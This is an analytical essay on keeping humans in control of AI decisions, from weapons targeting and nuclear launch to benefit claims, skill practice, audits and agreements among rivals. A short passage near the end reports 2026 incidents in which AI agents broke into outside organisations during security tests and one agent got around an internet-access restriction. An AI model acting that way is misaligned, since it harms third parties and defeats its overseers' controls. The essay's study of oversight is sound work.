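An army may still want quick approvals to attack more targets each day. In its new doctrine, the US military expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations". But an army can review more targets by assigning more people, whereas extra people don't help against a missile that arrives in 50 seconds. Suppose software proposes 100 targets a day. At 20 seconds each, one officer can approve them all in 33 minutes. At 20 minutes each, the work takes about 33 hours, or a little under seven hours for each of five officers. Trained analysts are scarce in wartime, but adding four takes few resources compared with the strikes themselves.

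Some targets fall between these two cases. A mobile missile launcher may drive away ten minutes after a drone finds it, which allows time for a quick check but not a thorough one. There is normally time to check a building or other fixed site against other information. This applies to the elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, whether or not AI contributed to the strike on it. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation in 2026.

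AI could help with such checks. Bloomberg reports that some targeting experts want software to compare proposed targets with public sources, such as Google Maps, and flag anomalies for a person to examine. The reviewer would then have independent evidence, as the child welfare staff in Allegheny County did. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

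### Drones without a radio link

Jamming can prevent human approval even when there is plenty of time for it. If the enemy blocks a drone's radio signal, its operator cannot approve a strike, so the drone must either abort or continue without approval. According to Just Security, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, select and strike targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous.

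Ukraine handled the same problem differently in June 2025, when it attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could continue towards them after losing the signal. People can therefore choose the targets even if they can't control the last part of the flight. This method works well for parked aircraft but less well for tanks that scatter.

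The two kinds of drone may differ mainly in their software and the orders given to their operators. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator decides whether it attacks. An army could remove that step without building a new drone, and a foreign inspector examining the hardware would see no difference.

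An arms control treaty is the closest thing to a regulator with authority over every competing country, but it is hard to enforce. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. In 2023 the UN proposed adopting a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, but governments still disagree about how to define them.

### Why nuclear weapons are different

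In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and provided for no inspections. The Senate committee's draft would turn the US side of the statement into law by prohibiting the use of AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

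Each country can keep this commitment without trusting the other. A country with nuclear submarines can still retaliate after an attack, so waiting for a person to decide need not remove its ability to respond, even if the other side has secretly automated its launches. A ship that waits to fire at a missile may sink, and an army that keeps people in control of its drones has no similar protection if the enemy's drones react faster.

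Automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons would also gain very little. A government may never have to make that decision, so there is no staff time to save and no backlog to clear. A mistaken launch could bring retaliation that destroys the country that made it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles.

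Leaders may still have to rush nuclear decisions. A missile fired from another continent arrives in about 30 minutes, and a leader who fears losing land-based missiles may have only a few of those minutes to decide whether to launch them before they are destroyed. Soviet leaders worried that an attack would kill them before they could give any order, so they had a system called Perimeter built to make retaliation possible after their deaths. By most accounts, even Perimeter left the final step to officers in a bunker.

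The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software that warns of an attack or proposes targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left the ban out of its draft. A president with six minutes to act on an AI system's warning would formally make the decision, but might have no independent way to check the warning.

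## Proposals for keeping human control, and whether they hold

Proposals for keeping people in control address different causes of failure. Regular practice, for example, is meant to prevent deskilling, and an agreement among rivals is meant to keep competition from weakening human review. A proposal can therefore work as intended and still leave an institution vulnerable to the other causes.

### Practice without the machine

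Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do the underlying task regularly without AI so they can still judge its output. They also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers record their own decisions before seeing the machine's. Employers could plant known errors and retrain or rotate anyone who misses them. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article, proposes making unaided practice the institution's duty instead of leaving it to each employee's good intentions.

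*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the strict US rules for keeping nuclear reactor operators in practice. Operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can resume, and every operator takes an annual test.

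Aviation rules are weaker than the World Economic Forum article's claim that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, only recommends manual practice and notes that some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing. *Manual Flight Operations*, an alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also encourages manual flying, after an analysis found an increase in handling errors. According to Gan and Gan, government auditors concluded in 2016 that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

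Pilots generally think manual flying skills can fade without regular use, according to a survey with 5,650 respondents summarised in *RASG-PA Safety Advisory 10B* from ICAO, the UN's aviation body. Simulator tests of 126 randomly selected airline pilots provide better evidence. Recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach more strongly than total experience did, though pilots who fly well by hand may also do it more often.

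Nobody has measured how much practice reviewers of AI decisions need. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which one AI-free day in five left people's capability 92% above the baseline. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about how people learn and forget, so it is weak evidence for any particular schedule.

Having people practise on live cases adds errors when the machine does the work better. Suppose officers get 100 claims in 1,000 wrong and the software gets 60 wrong. If officers decide every fifth claim unaided, they make 20 errors on those 200 claims where the software would have made 12, so the policy adds eight errors per 1,000 claims. An office can avoid this by having officers practise on closed cases with known answers, which takes staff time but also measures their skill. Gan and Gan note that simulated practice has outperformed traditional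 clinical training for some medical skills. Offices have to check for each task whether simulated practice covers the range of real cases.

Employers also have reasons to provide too little practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that a worker can take her skill to another employer, so the firm that paid for it gets only part of the benefit. Better software weakens the incentive further. In a numerical example by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a mediocre automated checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the best checker, the organisation detects 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it fails, because it no longer finds routine practice worth the cost.

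Retraining people after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. If skill fades by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, the organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than it needs. A rule could require people to practise enough to detect at least half of the errors during any failure. In the same example, this would cost nothing extra with the weaker software checkers and add about 15% to costs with the best one. A legal minimum therefore matters most where the software is best, because employers would otherwise let the practice stop there.

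Some practice may be unnecessary, since Pedersen and colleagues found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Testing reviewers without the software would show who needs practice. But practice mainly prepares reviewers to take over when the software fails. In many of the experiments, people with intact skills still worsened the decisions of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

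### Approval before an agency adopts the software

Green would exercise much of the control when an agency decides whether to adopt the software, rather than when a person reviews its output. The agency would first have to publish a written justification. It would reject some uses, which for Green include police facial recognition, however accurate the software. For other uses, it would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show the software can be trusted.

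| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy software | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

An accident insurance fund might let well-tested software calculate payments from a fixed formula but leave people to judge whether an unusual injury is work-related. If the fund wants people to supervise the software, it has to test the two together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring them after adoption.

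In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar process for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments publish a report on how they would use the technology, and the city council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting.

This proposal addresses nominal review and the habit of blaming the nearest employee. If an agency's leaders have publicly claimed that a caseworker can catch the software's errors, they can less easily blame her when she can't. Detroit's police chief said his department's system was wrong 96% of the time. Under this proposal, he would have had to defend it before any detective used it.

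The full proposal is largely untried. In a 2022 review of the field, Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and software together before adoption.

A serious objection is that governments may not be able to judge the evidence. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide. According to the World Economic Forum article, the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. A city council might approve any report with an impressive accuracy figure, which would replace nominal review by the caseworker with nominal review by the council.

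However, Green puts the burden of proof on the agency, and a council needs less expertise to reject a report with no test results than to run the tests itself. Several cities could also share one evaluation. This answer works better for a risk score that stays the same for years than for an AI agent whose developer replaces the model every few months, because the council's approval would soon apply to a system that no longer exists.

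### Reviewing a sample

If people can't examine every decision properly, they may still be able to examine some. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all correct is 0.99^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the reviewers need:

1 − 0.99^*n* ≥ 0.95, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

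They must therefore check 299 decisions. If exactly ten of the 1,000 are wrong, 258 are enough, because each correct decision they rule out makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be wrong. Both figures assume that the reviewers recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, the 299 rises to 598.

| Decisions checked | Chance of finding an error if reviewers notice all of them | Chance if reviewers notice half |
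|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 299 | 95% | 78% |
| 598 | 99.8% | 95% |

At the hypothetical insurance fund, where an officer can properly check 30 claims a day, checking the sample of 299 would take ten officers, and checking all 1,000 claims would take 34. The fund could learn from the sample that it has a problem, but the sample would contain only about three of the ten errors, and the other seven would still reach claimants. Sampling is also nearly useless against rare disasters, because detecting an error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions requires a sample of almost 30,000.

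Detecting common failures takes much smaller samples. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits of whether AI researchers understand the work that AI has done for them. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The proposal would also let auditors pick important or suspicious work, while keeping some audits random so that trends are visible.

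Review can be far more efficient when it targets the riskiest decisions. In an experiment on hiring software, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the highest bias scores identified 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%. This method only prioritises the kind of harm the score measures, so reviewers still need a random sample to find other kinds.

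In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) combine targeted and random review. A person checks every decision where the software's confidence is below a threshold, plus a random share of the rest. Each error the person finds then changes the threshold. Suppose the institution will tolerate 10% of errors going unreviewed and spot-checks 5% of confident decisions. An error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by a tenth of a step. An error found in a spot check raises it by 17 steps, because it represents about 20 errors among the confident decisions, 19 of which nobody reviewed.

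Over time, the share of errors that go unreviewed settles near 10% even if the confidence scores are poor, though the reviewer then has more work. The mathematical guarantee is weak when errors are rare. If a step is 0.01 on a confidence scale from 0 to 1, the guaranteed margin is 120 divided by the number of errors. It narrows to one percentage point only after 12,000 errors, or 1.2 million decisions at an error rate of 1%. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the reviewer corrects every error she sees, which the experiments on automation bias make doubtful.

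### Appeals and rules

Another option is to let software decide and have a person hear anyone who objects, which takes little staff time if few people do. But many people with good grounds never appeal. According to KFF, a US health policy organisation, insurers in the private part of Medicare refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 82% of those appealed. People made many of the original decisions, so the figures are weak evidence about software, but they show that appeals can work for those who make them and still leave most refusals unexamined.

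The refusals that nobody appealed were probably sounder on average, but no one knows by how much. Appeals also never reveal errors in the claimant's favour. An institution could cover both gaps by checking a random sample of all decisions, and it could send the most serious refusals to a person automatically.

People can also keep control by setting the rules that software applies. They might decide which evidence counts, or how many wrongful grants they would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. A committee that spends a month on such a rule influences every later case without delaying any of them. But rule-makers can't foresee every situation, which is why caseworkers and judges have discretion. Appeals can show where a rule works badly, if the person hearing them can make an exception and report the problem to the committee.

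Like the lender's checks on one application in ten, these arrangements delay few cases but leave most people without a human decision.

### Liability and licences

As the lender's case showed, a firm that must pay for all the harm its errors cause has more reason to keep a reviewer who prevents errors. But if a reviewer adds errors overall, raising liability gives the firm more reason to remove her. For example, if she adds two errors per 1,000 decisions and each costs the firm $5,000 in compensation, she costs it $10 per decision on top of her pay.

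Liability rewards accuracy regardless of who provides it. A legislature that wants a person for other reasons has to require one directly.

It also matters who is held liable. If it is the employee who approved the decision, she becomes a liability sponge, and the people who chose the software lose little. Green would hold employees responsible only for what anyone could reasonably expect of them. It is harder to hold companies responsible when several are involved. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how responsibility for an AI agent can be divided among the model's developer, the company that builds the agent and the organisation that uses it.

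The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims of AI errors to prove their case, then withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, include software. But they mainly cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't help someone wrongly refused a loan by software.

A licence reserves a task for qualified people. The owner of a nuclear plant, for example, can't save money by replacing reactor operators with unlicensed staff or software. The licence also gives operators a reason to refuse an unsafe order, since following it could end their careers.

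Economists have long objected that licences let existing practitioners limit entry and raise prices, as the guilds did. Customers may also turn to unlicensed substitutes, as patients do when they consult a chatbot. Regulators can reduce the first problem by testing skill instead of counting years of service, and by licensing anyone who passes. The second problem is smaller in markets where unlicensed substitutes are hard to get, such as electricity from nuclear reactors.

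### Agreements among rivals

If competition makes institutions give up human review, rivals could all agree to keep it. The following invented example shows two lenders' annual profits in millions of dollars, with the first lender's profit listed first.

| | Second lender keeps reviewers | Second lender drops them |
|---|---|---|
| First lender keeps reviewers | 100, 100 | 60, 130 |
| First lender drops them | 130, 60 | 90, 90 |

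Each lender earns more if both keep reviewers than if neither does. But each can gain by dropping its own reviewers, whatever the other does. A penalty of more than $30 million a year would remove that gain.

Without a penalty, the agreement might still last if each lender expects the other to retaliate. A lender that breaks it earns an extra $30 million in the first year, then $10 million less than before in every year after its rival follows, so it comes out behind only after more than three years of those losses. If the rival takes three years to notice, the gain is $90 million and breaking the agreement is much more attractive. Nominal review makes such a delay likely, because a lender can cut each review to a few seconds and still show a signature on every file. Regulators may also treat an agreement among lenders to keep a costly step as a cartel under competition law.

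Events at AI companies in 2026 are a partial test of these proposals because they show how rivals behave when restraint puts them at a disadvantage. The test is only partial because the events concern control over how companies develop AI, not a requirement that a person make a particular decision.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument from competition predicts this outcome when a promise binds only one company.

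Later that year, two companies did pause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

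Each company acted alone after its own systems had caused trouble, when continuing could have brought lawsuits or tighter regulation. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies will stop temporarily to fix a visible danger, but weak evidence that they would accept a lasting disadvantage against their rivals.

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. Three days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. In the lenders' example, one such holdout is enough to make restraint expensive for everyone else.

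On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. AP and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The auditors might make it easier to notice when a company violates the accord. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Chinese developers did not sign it. Its reported terms don't limit the pace of development or require a person to approve anything.

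Agreements with legal force have a better record. US railroads kept firemen on diesels for decades because a labour agreement bound nearly every railroad, and the dockworkers' current contract restricts automated cranes. In both cases a union could strike if an employer broke the agreement, but AI companies face no counterpart with that power.

### What people want and what they pay for

In surveys, many people say they want a person to make important decisions about them. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked roughly 11,000 US adults whether AI should make final hiring decisions, and 71% were opposed while 7% were in favour. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would be worse. Many respondents therefore seem to object for reasons other than consistency. Green cites research in which people considered algorithmic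 decisions less fair and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

The Pew survey is almost four years old, and opinions may have changed as more people use AI. Pew also didn't ask respondents to give anything up. In a survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner a year later, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and 53% would consider switching to a competitor over it, though considering a switch is much easier than paying a higher price.

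Experiments give some evidence that people prefer human care and would pay more for it. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do it, compared with roughly a quarter when a computer would, although both were described as equally accurate. In another experiment, participants were willing to pay less for automated care than for human care.

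Some taxi passengers, by contrast, have paid more to ride without a human driver. Obi, an app that compares fares, looked at almost 90,000 ride offers in San Francisco in spring 2025. A Waymo cost about $20 on average, an Uber about $16 and a Lyft about $14, yet Waymo still had plenty of customers. Some may have paid for the novelty or the privacy. Drivers also don't judge their passengers, so people who don't value having a human driver may still value having a human decision-maker.

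Even a strong preference for human decisions may have little effect on the market if the person affected isn't the customer. A job applicant doesn't choose the employer's hiring software, and someone claiming a disability benefit can't take her claim to a more attentive agency. If institutions provided human decisions only to those who paid extra, poorer borrowers would be left with automated scores.

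### The case for dropping some requirements

The first argument for dropping certain requirements for human decision-makers is that human decisions harm some people. In the earlier example of officers who decide claims with software, keeping the officers produces 20 extra errors per 1,000 claims. Nobody can identify the claimants who would have received the right decision without the officers, so those claimants have no reason to complain about the rule. Gaube and colleagues, who support human oversight, acknowledge that it can introduce inaccuracies and biases.

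The gains from relying on software could be large. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used New York City records to simulate decisions on whether to jail defendants before trial. They estimated that an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. They had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, and judges care about things besides the risk of crime. But even a fraction of that improvement would keep many people out of jail.

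Human decisions can also be arbitrary. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum cases, found that Colombian applicants at one immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and 88% before another. Software might apply a bad rule, but it would usually apply the same rule to both applicants, and a lawyer could challenge that rule once for everybody.

Delay harms people too. A family whose valid claim waits three weeks for a signature may fall behind on its rent, and a ship's crew may die while an officer decides whether to fire at a missile. If the review is only nominal, removing it takes away no real protection and could even help, because managers could no longer answer criticism of the software by pointing to the person who signs.

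For such reasons, the legal scholar Aziz Huq opposes a general right to a human decision. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead, so that effort goes into making the software accurate and fair. Green accepts part of this argument. He thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse when they need little discretion and tests show the software is trustworthy.

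A broader version holds that people will no longer need to oversee AI once developers have learned to give it the right goals. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training AI on the approval of tired reviewers won't achieve it.

The case for dropping a human-approval requirement depends on measurements that could be wrong or go out of date. A test on ordinary claims may miss a rare failure, and it counts only the outcomes someone chose to record. Dropping a requirement is also hard to reverse, because an institution that has dismissed its reviewers may need years to train new ones. A legislature could reduce both risks by first removing human approval for decisions where mistakes are easy to correct, such as granting small benefits, and by keeping enough people to check a sample and take over if results worsen.

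### The case for a human decision at a cost in accuracy

Others believe some decisions need a person even if software would make fewer mistakes. The computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that treating someone justly as an individual requires human judgment about whether a general rule fits her case. Software trained on past cases estimates what usually happens in cases like hers, but a judge can decide that the usual treatment would be wrong in her case, for a reason that did not arise in any earlier one.

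This argument is partly about accuracy, since a person who notices such a reason makes a better decision. Another argument is that who makes a decision matters in itself. A court that sends someone to prison exercises power on the public's behalf, so someone who belongs to that public should take responsibility for it. That person can explain her reasons, answer objections, and be removed or disgraced if she abuses her position. Software can produce an explanation, but a false explanation has no consequences for the software.

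Legal systems already sacrifice some accuracy for legitimacy. Courts exclude reliable evidence that the police obtained illegally. Many countries let juries of untrained citizens decide serious criminal cases, although a panel of experts might make fewer errors. Research on procedural justice, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, finds that people are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if they had a chance to speak and felt the authority treated them with respect. If defendants stopped accepting courts as legitimate, the loss could outweigh a modest gain in accuracy.

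Human decision-makers can also limit what a government does. Kulveit and colleagues made this point about soldiers and police who refuse orders, and it applies to judges and benefits officials too. A government that wants to punish its opponents needs many officials to cooperate, and some will resign or tell a journalist. If software made the decisions instead, the government could change it without asking those officials. Counting correct decisions would not measure this benefit of human decision-makers, which might not appear for decades.

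The usual objection is that other people suffer for the sake of legitimacy. In the earlier example, keeping human decision-makers leads to 20 additional errors per 1,000 claims, and a claimant who wrongly loses her benefit may not be consoled that a person made the mistake. Defenders can answer that the number of extra errors worth accepting should depend on the decision. Legitimacy may justify them when a court considers taking a child from her parents, but not when an agency calculates a fuel allowance. Defenders might also let the person affected choose, so that a claimant who prefers the software's lower error rate can have it decide her claim.

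Their argument doesn't support nominal review, because a claimant gets no hearing when an officer approves her file in 108 seconds. Giving her one would mean either paying for something like the 34 officers in the hypothetical fund or requiring a human decision in far fewer cases.
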